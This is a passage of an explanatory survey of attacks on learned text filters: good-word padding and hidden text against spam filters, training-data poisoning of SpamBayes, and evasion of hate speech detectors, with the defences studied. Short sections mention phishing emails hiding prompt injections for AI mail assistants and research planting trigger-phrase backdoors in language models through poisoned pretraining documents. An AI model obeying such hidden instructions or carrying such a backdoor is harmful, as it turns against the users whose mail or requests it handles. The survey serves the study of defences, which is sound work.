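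The first bracket is the ratio of spam to legitimate mail in general. The second compares how likely this set of words is in each kind of mail. The filter can't measure that directly, because it has probably never seen exactly this set of words before. Naive Bayes therefore assumes that, within each kind of mail, every word occurs independently of the others. The second bracket then becomes a product with one ratio for each word, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

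log odds = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(*w*ᵢ | spam) / P(*w*ᵢ | legitimate)]

Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio. It is positive if the word is more common in spam, negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and zero if it is equally common in both. Naive Bayes therefore computes a weighted score, with weights that come from counting. The full formula also treats the absence of a word as evidence, but for most words this barely changes the score, so the example below ignores it.

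The shares in this table are invented, and the weights are logarithms to base 2, so each point doubles the odds.

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *casino* | 8% | 0.5% | 16 | +4 |
| *pills* | 4% | 0.5% | 8 | +3 |
| *meeting* | 1% | 8% | 1/8 | −3 |
| *attached* | 2% | 8% | 1/4 | −2 |
| *Thursday* | 1% | 4% | 1/4 | −2 |

If half of all mail is spam, the first term of the sum is zero. An email with *casino* and *pills* then scores 7, or odds of 128 to 1 that it is spam. Adding *meeting* and *attached* lowers the score to 2, or odds of 4 to 1, and adding *Thursday* lowers it to 0, or even odds. A filter that blocks mail at odds of 10 to 1 or more would stop the original and pass both longer versions.

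The independence assumption in naive Bayes helps the spammer. A person would find it strange for a pill advertisement to mention an attachment for Thursday's meeting, but the filter scores each word separately, so the odd combination doesn't count against the message.

Lowd and Meek also tested a maximum entropy filter, better known today as logistic regression. It adds up word weights in the same way, but training adjusts all the weights together to fit the labelled examples instead of calculating each one from the counts for that word alone.

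### Random words and common words

Spammers were already adding random words to their messages in 2004, when Wittel and Wu tested whether more carefully chosen words would work better (*On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*). They trained two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on mail from a collection of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then added between 10 and 400 words to one very short spam email, an advertisement for spyware-removal software. For each number of added words, they made 1,000 versions with random dictionary words and 1,000 with common English words, excluding a few that sounded like spam.

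CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. The table gives the number of messages out of 1,000 that SpamBayes classified as legitimate.

| Words added | Random dictionary words | Common English words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 829 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 |

Padding made of common words therefore needed to be only about a quarter as long. Even 50 common words moved 984 of the 1,000 messages from "spam" to "unsure". Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, since 735 of the versions with 100 common words still passed as legitimate.

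The experiment used a single spam email with very few words of its own, so the added words had little to outweigh. The filters were also trained differently, SpamBayes on all 6,000 messages and CRM114 only on those it misclassified, as its manual recommended. The results don't establish which difference between the filters protected CRM114. Adding common words even tended to raise CRM114's spam score, possibly because some sequences of them resembled spam.

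### How many good words it took

Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test, using messages that volunteers on Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had received and labelled. The researchers trained both of their filters on 500,000 of these messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. The filters had weights for almost 290,000 features, mostly words.

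The researchers set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is far too high for practical use, although some of the apparent errors were labelling mistakes by the volunteers. It probably made the filters look stronger than they would be in real use, because a lower threshold blocks more spam and makes spam harder to disguise. The filters were more vulnerable when the researchers briefly tried a rate of 5%.

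The study measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. In some tests the attacker had no contact with the filter and had to guess which words were good. The researchers took word frequencies from Reuters news articles, written English, spoken English and USENET discussion groups. They tried the most frequent words from each source and then the words that were much more frequent there than in a public archive of spam. In other tests the attacker had an account behind the filter and could send test messages to find out which words lowered the score.

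| How the attacker chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from a dictionary | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Frequent in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Frequent in ordinary English, rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| By testing, any good words | 59 | 20 |
| By testing, the strongest good words | 29 | 9 |

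The ranges reflect the four sources of English. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and USENET was the reverse. Lowd and Meek concluded that 150 words or fewer would beat either filter without feedback, but this assumes the attacker happened to pick the right source. An attacker who didn't know which filter was in use would have needed about 256 words, taken from spoken English, to be sure of beating both.

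Feedback drastically reduced the number of words a spammer had to add, but finding any good words took 3,000 to 4,300 test messages, and finding the strongest took more than 60,000. Lowd and Meek thought that even 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for someone who wanted to get ten million emails past a filter, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

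With no attacker present, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was much easier to beat with feedback because its training had given a few words very large weights. Its most negative word alone provided 63% of the reduction needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When the researchers retrained it to favour smaller weights, an attacker needed 60% to 100% more words, but naive Bayes was still harder to beat.

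Most of these figures are estimates from the average weights of the words. Lowd and Meek also attacked the filters directly, adding up to 100 words to each spam message from lists of 1,000 that they had found by testing. When they added the strongest words, naive Bayes let through 87% of the spam it had been blocking, and the maximum entropy filter let through 99.9%.

### Why random words failed

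A random dictionary word is usually rare in all email, so even if it lowers a message's spam score, it may not lower it by much. By 2004, adding random words raised the score on average. Spammers had used them so much that obscure words were more common in spam than in legitimate mail, and the filters had given them positive weights. Adding 132 random words to a typical blocked message roughly doubled the amount by which its naive Bayes score exceeded the blocking threshold.

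Very common words don't help much either, because spammers use them too, so their weights are close to zero. A word that occurs in 52% of legitimate mail and 50% of spam has a weight of about −0.06, and it would take more than 50 such words to match the single *meeting* in the earlier example. The best good words are common enough in legitimate mail for the filter to have learned them, but rare in spam.

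Wittel and Wu's results don't fit this account perfectly, because hundreds of random words did get their advertisement past SpamBayes. They suggested that their training mail or how the filter calculated scores might explain the difference. If their training spam contained less random text than Hotmail's, for instance, SpamBayes would have been less likely to treat obscure words as suspicious.

### Retraining

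Spammers had overused random words until they no longer helped spam get through, and Lowd and Meek hoped that retraining filters could make good words useless too. They added examples of the attack to the training data, with extra weight, and retrained both filters. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, and in most cases slightly more. Even the maximum entropy filter, which had let nearly all the spam through before retraining, blocked only 0.15% less than it originally had when it faced the strongest words.

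This test favoured the filters, since the attacker kept using the same 1,000 words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that the defence works only if a filter can learn faster than spammers can find new words. They rejected two alternatives. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the words in ordinary paragraphs or use a language model to write sentences around them. A filter could also give unreliable answers to confuse an attacker testing it, but the attacker could repeat each test and take the average, while ordinary users would suffer from the deliberate mistakes.

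Later experiments showed that good words can become evidence of spam. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, added good words to half of the spam in their training data. Once they had added 30 to each of those messages, good words in new spam began to make the filters more likely to catch it. This helps against a spammer who keeps using the same vocabulary. But those words are also common in legitimate mail, so retraining can make the filter more likely to flag ordinary messages. An attacker can exploit this by deliberately sending spam that corrupts a filter's training.

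### Judging a message by its worst segment

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a defence that did not depend on having seen the attack before. Their filter divides an email into segments, estimates the probability that each one is legitimate, and multiplies the results:

P(message legitimate) = P(segment 1 legitimate) × … × P(segment *n* legitimate)

No factor can exceed 1, so the message can't look more legitimate than its most suspicious segment. Suppose three segments have probabilities of 5%, 90% and 80% of being legitimate. Multiplying them gives the message a probability of 3.6%. If a spammer adds enough good words to raise the third segment to 100%, the message still reaches only 4.5%. Under naive Bayes, by contrast, enough good words can cancel any amount of evidence that a message is spam.

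The protection depends on keeping the good words away from the suspicious ones. Jorgensen and colleagues tried several ways to divide a message. One cut it in half, and another sorted its words, regardless of position, into three groups: typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and neutral.

They used 36,674 emails from a public collection, each time training the filters on older mail and testing them on newer mail. They padded half of the spam with up to 500 good words. To make the filters comparable, they set each one's threshold so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam, then measured recall, the share of all spam that it caught.

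| Filter | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 words added to half the spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes, whole message | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Segments: two halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Segments: three groups of words | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only half of the spam contained added words, so a recall of 0.500 is consistent with naive Bayes catching the unaltered half and missing nearly all the rest. It did this badly even though only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used.

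Cutting messages in half gave limited protection because a long enough block of good words extends into both halves. When the researchers scattered the good words through the message instead of appending them, recall fell further, to 0.506. Scattering did not affect the three groups of words, because the filter sorts each word by type wherever it appears.

Sorting by word type was still not a complete defence. In an extreme test, Jorgensen and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the training data and added every good word the filter used to every spam message. Recall fell to 0.743 and precision to 0.772. For logistic regression on the whole message, recall fell to 0.057. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, although they thought it unrealistic for a spammer to know so much.

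Segments also increase false alarms, especially in long messages. Let *q* be the chance that the filter wrongly flags one harmless segment. If the segments are independent, a harmless message with *n* segments passes only if the filter clears all of them, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.1%, the rate for the whole message rises quickly with its length:

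| Segments in the message | Chance of a false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

A filter that is right about 99.9% of harmless segments would still block almost one in ten harmless messages with 100 segments. To block only 0.1% of those messages, it could misclassify only about one in 100,000 harmless segments. That would require a stricter test for calling a segment spam, so the filter would miss more real spam.

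Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, because the segments of one email share an author and a subject. A medical newsletter might set off several false alarms at once while most other emails set off none. The true false alarm rate for an email with 100 segments could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the errors always occur together, to 10%, if they never do. The filters that Jorgensen and colleagues tested avoided most of this problem by using only two or three segments. Without an attack, the version with three groups caught 96.3% of spam, compared with 98.6% for ordinary logistic regression at the same precision.

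### Filters without negative weights

A more radical defence is to forbid negative weights, so that no added word can lower a message's score. Fleshman and colleagues showed in spam experiments that this stops the good word attack. They note that legitimate mail is still useful in training, where it helps determine how much suspicious vocabulary a message can contain before the filter blocks it.

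The loss of accuracy on ordinary mail came from wrongly blocked legitimate messages as well as missed spam. The share of blocked messages that were legitimate rose from 2.6% to 8.8% on the 2006 collection and from 0.1% to 3.8% on the 2007 collection.

Jorgensen and colleagues had found a similar drawback ten years earlier. When they trained logistic regression only on words typical of spam, added words had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam. Removing the neutral and legitimate groups from their three-group filter had much the same result, with a maximum recall of 75.7%. These results show that good words are useful evidence when spammers haven't added them.

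Fleshman and colleagues obtained better results with malware, their main interest. They tested a neural network that reads a program file's raw contents and decides whether the file is malicious. An attacker who added unused data to malicious files got 95.4% of them past the ordinary network, but only 0.6% past one without negative weights. Ruling out negative weights lowered accuracy with no attacker from 94.1% to 89.4%, almost entirely because the network missed more malware.

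In theory, none of the files should have escaped detection. The network filled the empty space after short files with a special marker, which it had learned to count slightly against a file. The added data replaced some of these markers and so lowered the score. The theoretical guarantee therefore holds only if adding material can't remove anything that counted against the file.

Fleshman and colleagues also suggested running both kinds of filter and switching to the one without negative weights when there are signs of an attack. This would avoid most of the loss of accuracy in normal use, but they did not test it, and it requires a reliable way to recognise an attack.

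### Irrelevant text in today's malicious email

Spammers still add harmless text to their messages, but they now often hide it from the recipient. Most email uses HTML, the formatting language of web pages, so a message can contain text that a filter scans but the recipient never sees. With the padding hidden, the recipient no longer has to read through paragraphs of nonsense to find the advertisement.

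Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, give the clearest estimate of how common this is. They inspected 386 phishing emails that users had reported to a French organisation in 2024. They found meaningful but irrelevant text hidden in 15.3% of the emails, including news articles, Wikipedia passages and copies of ordinary business emails. They found long strings of random characters hidden in 15.1%, and some emails contained both. The sample is small and may overstate how common the practice is among all phishing emails, because users can report only the messages that reach them.

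Dalmiere and colleagues also ran every email through SpamAssassin to see whether hidden text was associated with a lower spam score. Neither kind of text was, after they accounted for the other tricks in the same emails. The estimates pointed towards higher scores but were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Some of SpamAssassin's rules check a message's structure, so it doesn't rely on word weights alone. The study measured associations in one version of one filter, and didn't test how the same emails would have scored without the hidden text.

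Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 and wrote that such emails "routinely embed invisible text to evade detection". They removed this text before their analysis because they were studying what victims see. They did not report how many emails contained it.

The security company Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April 2026 that promised shopping rewards or gift cards and concealed unrelated stories or project notes. The hidden text used words such as *puppy*, *training* and *rhythm* to offset *rewards*, *expires* and *card*. This is the good word attack in almost its original form. Barracuda adds that AI can now write endless different stories for such emails at almost no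 cost, a development Lowd and Meek anticipated in 2005. However, Barracuda counted only emails it detected, so the figure doesn't measure how often the padding worked.

Hidden text can also interfere with other parts of a filter. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes an English phishing email whose hidden French words misled Microsoft's language detection. In another example, a short hidden passage led a small language model to describe a phishing email's purpose as scheduling a meeting instead of requesting an action. These are individual cases, and Cisco Talos did not measure how often such attacks succeed.

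Some campaigns instead respell suspicious words by hiding characters inside them. Microsoft (2026) tracked one that ran at high volume from February to May 2026 and reached 2.37 million messages in a day. The emails offered business loans and used invisible characters to split words such as *funding*. Other defences, such as checks on the sender and the links, flagged more than 99% of the messages. The invisible characters also became a warning sign, because ordinary emails almost never contain them. However, Microsoft's first search for them produced false alarms on emails containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters.

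Hidden text in general is a less reliable warning sign. Cisco Talos found it far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but honest companies also hide parts of their emails, for example to show one layout on phones and another on computers. A filter that blocked every email with hidden content would block many newsletters.

A better defence is to ignore whatever the recipient can't see. A filter can delete hidden text before it calculates a score, or turn the email into an image and read the words from that. *VBSF*, a filter published in 2025, uses the second approach, and Microsoft's filter can do the same. Reading text from images takes more computing power, but it also helps with the more common trick of putting the main message in an image, where a filter that reads only text would find almost nothing. In the sample that Dalmiere and colleagues studied, 47% of the emails did this.

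This defence doesn't stop the original good word attack, in which the recipient can see the padding. But it forces the spammer to show the recipient the stories about puppies along with the gift card offer, which may make the offer less believable.

Attackers have recently begun using hidden text for prompt injection as well. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda has found phishing emails containing concealed instructions for the AI assistants that read people's mail.

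## SpamBayes: decoy words that corrupt a filter's training

Retraining can teach a filter to treat good words as signs of spam, so an attacker can use it to get legitimate mail blocked. This is a form of poisoning, or feeding a learning filter examples that make its later decisions wrong. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words such as *meeting* and *Thursday*. When the filter or its user correctly labels these emails as spam, the filter learns from them and becomes more likely to treat a genuine email about Thursday's meeting as spam. Unlike padded advertisements, these emails can work without reaching an inbox.

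In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on SpamBayes, which people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, such as every week, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over its headers, and every attack email enters the training data labelled as spam.

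### One word's score before and after

SpamBayes gives each email one of three labels: spam, legitimate ("ham") or unsure. Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues counted a legitimate email labelled unsure as nearly as bad as one labelled spam. A user who has to check a second folder for real mail gets little benefit from the filter, and none if every message is labelled unsure.

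Like naive Bayes, SpamBayes scores each word separately. If a word occurs in a share *s* of the spam in the training data and a share *h* of the legitimate mail, its raw score is

*P* = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

A word found only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one found only in spam scores 1. Because a few emails are weak evidence, SpamBayes then pulls the score towards a preset value *x*:

*f* = (*k* × *x* + *n* × *P*) / (*k* + *n*)

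Here *n* is the number of training emails that contain the word and *k* sets how strong the pull is.

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and an attacker adds 101 spam emails containing every word in the dictionary. The word counts below are invented, and the scores are raw.

| Word | Legitimate emails with the word | Spam with the word, before and after | Score before | Score after |
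| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *meeting* | 400 | 50, then 151 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| *surveyor* | 20 | 2, then 103 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

With *k* = 1 and *x* = 0.5, the adjusted score for *surveyor* rises from 0.11 to 0.83, so the adjustment barely protects the word.

The attack does much more damage to the scores of uncommon words. The 101 emails make up about 2% of the spam, so any dictionary word that occurs in less than about 2% of legitimate mail now scores above 0.5. *Meeting* is common enough to remain a sign of legitimate mail, though a weaker one. But most words are rare, and a surveyor's emails will contain plenty of them.

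SpamBayes gives each email a score from 0 to 1 by combining its most extreme word scores, up to 150 of them, and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it labels an email legitimate if the email's score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

### Sending the whole dictionary

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should put as many words as possible in the attack email. Adding a word raises that word's spam score without changing the scores of the others, and a higher word score never lowers the score of a message that contains the word. The ideal attack email would contain every word, name and misspelling that might appear in the victim's mail. Nobody can write that email, but the researchers could simulate its effect.

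They also tried two practical versions, one using the 98,568 words in a spell-checker's dictionary and the other using the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet discussion groups. The test mail came from a public collection of 92,189 emails, made up mainly of mail from the energy company Enron with spam added. In the main test, they trained the filter on 10,000 of these emails, half of them spam.

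With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary version did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings that people use in real emails. The simulated ideal attack quickly made SpamBayes label all legitimate mail as spam. Nelson and colleagues concluded that when attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on. A spammer might want this, since a victim who turns the filter off sees all the advertisements.

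The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack emails were far longer than ordinary ones. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail combined. An average email had roughly 300 words and an attack email 90,000, so a filter could catch the attack by checking length. The researchers acknowledged that an attack with fewer words would probably be harder to detect, but they did not test one.

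Justin Mason, who had co-written an earlier study of a similar attack, suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that the filter learn only a limited number of words from each message (*interesting paper*, Mason, 2008). The example above suggests that this would help a lot. If the limit were 300 words, an attacker who spread 90,000 words evenly over many emails could put each word in only one attack email out of 300. However many emails the attacker sent, *surveyor* could not appear in more than about 0.33% of spam, and its score would stay below 0.5. But the limit would not stop an attacker who repeated 300 well-chosen words in every email.

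### Blocking one chosen email

Nelson and colleagues called this more selective approach a focused attack. Their example is a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. The customer's filter learns to associate those words with spam and diverts the bid when it arrives.

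The researchers randomly picked 20 legitimate emails as targets. For each, they trained SpamBayes on a fresh inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 300 attack emails. (The paper gives this as 16% of the training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) They varied how much the attacker knew by setting the chance of correctly guessing each word in the target. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words, the attack still changed the label of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 20 targets, each email accounts for five percentage points, so these results are approximate.

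Partial knowledge of the target was enough because wrong guesses did little to weaken the attack. The spam scores of the words the attacker included rose sharply, while those of the target's other words fell only slightly, because they now appeared in a smaller share of the spam. Bids may also follow a common template, which would make many of the words easy to guess.

### Two defences

The researchers' better defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each email before the filter learns from it. It works as follows:

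1. Draw a small training set of 20 emails and a separate test set of 50.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the email under suspicion.
3. Compare how many mistakes the two filters make on the test set.
4. Repeat this with five different draws, and reject the email if it makes the results much worse on average.

This defence caught every dictionary attack email in the experiment and did not reject any of the 120 ordinary spam emails. Each attack email caused the filter to lose at least 6.8 correctly labelled legitimate emails on average, while no ordinary spam email caused a loss of more than 4.4. However, the experiment was small, and the researchers called it preliminary. The defence also takes a lot of computation, because each new email requires ten small training runs.

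The defense failed against the focused attack because the test set consists of mail that has already arrived, and the focused attack harms an email that hasn't arrived yet. A defender could add old bids to the test set, but would have to guess which kind of email an attacker would target.

The other defence was to move the thresholds. Poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the researchers hoped that legitimate mail would still score lower than spam and that new thresholds could separate them. They trained SpamBayes on half of the mail, scored the other half, and set the thresholds from the results. With the new thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam during a dictionary attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount unsure. But it labelled almost all spam unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages. Spam that already scores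 close to 1 has little room to rise, which is probably why the scores of legitimate mail moved closer to those of spam. The paper's conclusion calls both defences successful, which is too generous to this one, because it protected legitimate mail by giving up most of the filter's ability to identify spam.

### Whether spammers did this

People had been arguing about poisoning for years before the Berkeley experiments. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' opinions on it matched what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said poisoning worked against statistical ones, while Process Software, which sold a statistical filter, said it had little effect. Graham-Cumming had an interest too, as the developer of POPFile, another statistical filter.

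Part of the disagreement was about what the word meant. Most of the attacks in the review were good word attacks, which can work without changing what the filter has learned. Graham-Cumming treated attempts to cause false positives as a separate type. He found one published test of them, a 2004 study by Mason, Henry Stern and Michael Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one experiment and from 94% to 84% in another.

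Graham-Cumming also tried a new method, filling a filter's memory with spam emails that each contained one meaningless word, to make every real spam word seem rarer. It took 341,700 of these emails to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered. The review's conclusion was that poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

That was reasonable on the evidence of early 2006, but later experiments weakened it. Graham-Cumming recommended regular retraining as a defence, and two years later Nelson and colleagues exploited it in their attack. Graham-Cumming himself had by then helped to find an easier attack. For *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006), the two sent POPFile three spam emails, each with *thanks*, *next* and *end* repeated 1,000 times. POPFile let them through, and the user then marked them as spam. After that, POPFile classified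 as spam a harmless short note that thanked the recipient for a message and promised to look at it the following week. Guillion and Graham-Cumming had picked the three words to match that note. The attack also relied on POPFile counting every repetition, whereas SpamBayes counts a word only once per message.

None of these experiments shows that spammers poisoned filters on purpose, though spammers certainly sent the kind of text that could do it. In a 2004 exchange on the SpamBayes list, *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, a user complained that spammers had begun adding short stories and lists of innocent words, and that the filter now rated more than half of the spam no higher than suspect. Skip Montanaro replied that he got lots of spam and had no such problem. Both were talking about spam getting through, not about legitimate mail being blocked. In 2008 Mason wrote that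 he had not seen spammers use the attack he and his co-authors described in 2004.

Spammers also had little reason to try. An email that only poisons a filter doesn't sell anything, and if the victim turns the filter off, every other spammer benefits too. A focused attack makes more sense for a business rival or a personal enemy. It would also be hard to notice, because the victim doesn't know that an email is missing. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that dictionary attacks were rare, but much weaker evidence that focused attacks were.

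Attackers later tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, but in the opposite direction. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to deliver them. They falsified the labels, which Nelson and colleagues had assumed were always correct. Among other defences, Bursztein recommended limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, and testing each new version of a filter on a fixed collection of known good and bad messages before releasing it. Such a test resembles Reject On Negative Impact, but applies to the whole filter instead of to each email. It would probably miss a focused attack for the same reason that Reject On Negative Impact does.

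### Poisoned documents in language models

Poisoning also works on large language models, which learn from text collected from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

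The language model generated text and behaved normally unless the trigger phrase appeared, whereas the attack on SpamBayes had no trigger and damaged the filtering of everyday mail. Extra clean mail also weakens the SpamBayes attack, because a word's score depends on the share of emails that contain it. If the inbox in the earlier example were ten times larger, the same 101 emails would raise the score of *surveyor* only to 0.38. In the language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data.

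Souly and colleagues measured the figure of 250 documents for one simple behaviour, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more complex behaviour with 250 documents and found no effect when they tested for it after such training.

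## Hate speech detectors and the word "love"

Online platforms look for hate speech using classifiers that, like spam filters, learn from labelled examples. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues tried the good word attack on seven hate speech detectors from earlier research. Adding 10 to 50 harmless words to each hateful post weakened six of them. Another attack deleted all the spaces in each post and added only the word "love", and five of the seven detectors then caught almost none of the hateful posts.

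### Seven detectors

Two of the detectors split text into runs of one to five characters and were trained on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, 12% of which were personal attacks. The other five used whole words and were trained on collections of about 2,400 to 25,000 Twitter posts. One collection combined racist and sexist posts, one focused on hatred of refugees and Muslims, and one separated hate speech from posts that were merely offensive.

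Two of the seven detectors were logistic regressions, and the other five were neural networks. Four of the networks processed a post's words in order, so they could in principle have learned how words change one another's meaning.

Gröndahl and colleagues padded the hateful test posts with randomly chosen words. They took the words either from the 1,000 most common in a large collection of books, leaving out words such as *the*, or from the harmless posts in the detector's training data. To use the training posts, an attacker must know or guess what data the detector learned from. The table gives F1 scores for hate speech, including scores from a separate test in which the researchers only deleted the spaces.

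| Detector and training data | Unaltered | Common words added | Words from harmless posts added | Spaces deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters, logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Characters, neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Words, neural network, hateful against all other tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Words, neural network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
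| Words, neural network, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Words, second type of network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Words, logistic regression, three classes of tweet | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

### Why the neural networks failed too

A threat is still a threat if its author adds thirty words about the weather, but the detectors had no rule for this. They had learned from training which words are associated with hateful posts and which with harmless ones, and they classified each post by the balance between the two. Gröndahl and colleagues call this deciding by "prevalence" instead of "presence". A network that reads words in order could have learned to ignore an unrelated ending, but its training examples probably contained few such endings.

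The more complex networks also seem to have learned little that the simpler models missed. The researchers trained four of the designs on each collection separately, and the four scores on any one collection differed by at most 0.07.

The only detector that withstood the added words classified posts as hateful, offensive or neither. Most of its non-hateful training examples were offensive. Common words rarely suggest that a post is offensive, so adding them seldom moved a hateful post into that class. This protection came from an imbalance in the training data, and the detector still failed when the spaces between words were removed.

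Reading individual characters instead of whole words helped detectors most when the researchers changed the spacing. *Youareanidiot* still contains *idiot*, but a detector that uses whole words treats it as one unknown word. Inserting extra spaces inside words had no effect on the character-based detectors. Added words work differently because they leave the insult intact and give the detector evidence that the message isn't hateful.

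The character-based detectors lost less than most of the others when the researchers added words, but the length of the posts may explain the difference. The Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words and the tweets about 20. Adding thirty words lengthens an average comment by about a third but more than doubles the length of an average tweet.

### How much "love" contributed

Once the spaces are removed from a message, a word-based detector's decision depends on whether it associates unknown words with hate. Gröndahl and colleagues added "love", which they expected to be rare in hate speech, to make the detectors more likely to classify the text as harmless. The F1 scores of all five word-based detectors fell to 0.01 or less, and those of the character-based detectors fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

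Despite the paper's title, adding "love" contributed very little to the drop in scores. Deleting the spaces alone reduced the word-based detectors' scores to 0.01 or less and the character-based detectors' scores to 0.54 and 0.56. The attack is mostly respelling, and software that separates run-together words can undo much of it.

The researchers also tried the attack on Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw that rates the "toxicity" of comments from 0 to 1. They used nine insulting sentences, such as one calling Trump voters morons. The original sentences scored 0.88 to 0.99, and the altered versions scored 0.15 to 0.37. Perspective labelled comments scoring below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic. Nine sentences are too few to estimate how often the attack would work.

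In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues had lowered the same sentences' scores to between 0.02 and 0.20 by adding typos, punctuation and extra spaces. When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated those changes a year later, the sentences scored between 0.38 and 0.94, so Perspective had evidently become better at recognizing altered words.

### What the detectors had learned

The detectors also did badly on datasets they had not been trained on, even when nobody was trying to fool them. Gröndahl and colleagues measured this with an F1 score averaged over hateful and harmless posts. The six two-class detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on their own datasets and between 0.11 and 0.51 on the others.

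Roughly two thirds of the 18 cross-collection scores were no better than those of a filter that flagged nothing. Such a filter would have scored between about 0.41 and 0.49 if the test posts had the same mix of hateful and harmless posts as the full collections, because it would have been right about all the harmless ones.

The detectors failed partly because the collections defined hate differently. A detector trained to find sexism can reasonably ignore a personal attack on a Wikipedia editor. But the failures also suggest that the detectors had learned the vocabulary of particular collections more than any general idea of hatred. That would make them easier to defeat with padding, since a detector that relies on vocabulary can't tell that the added words are irrelevant.

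The same reliance on vocabulary produced false alarms. The researchers gave five of the detectors tweets that were offensive but not hateful, and four of them labelled 60% to 77% of the tweets as hate speech. The fifth classified about 89% correctly, but this was because more than 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and it treated unknown words as a sign of harmless text. Perspective scored "I love you" at 0.02, and the same phrase with a swear word in the middle at 0.77.

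Gröndahl and colleagues suggested going back to keyword lists, which ignore everything except hateful words. That would stop padding from working, but it would bring back the any-match rule's false alarms.

### Retraining on altered examples

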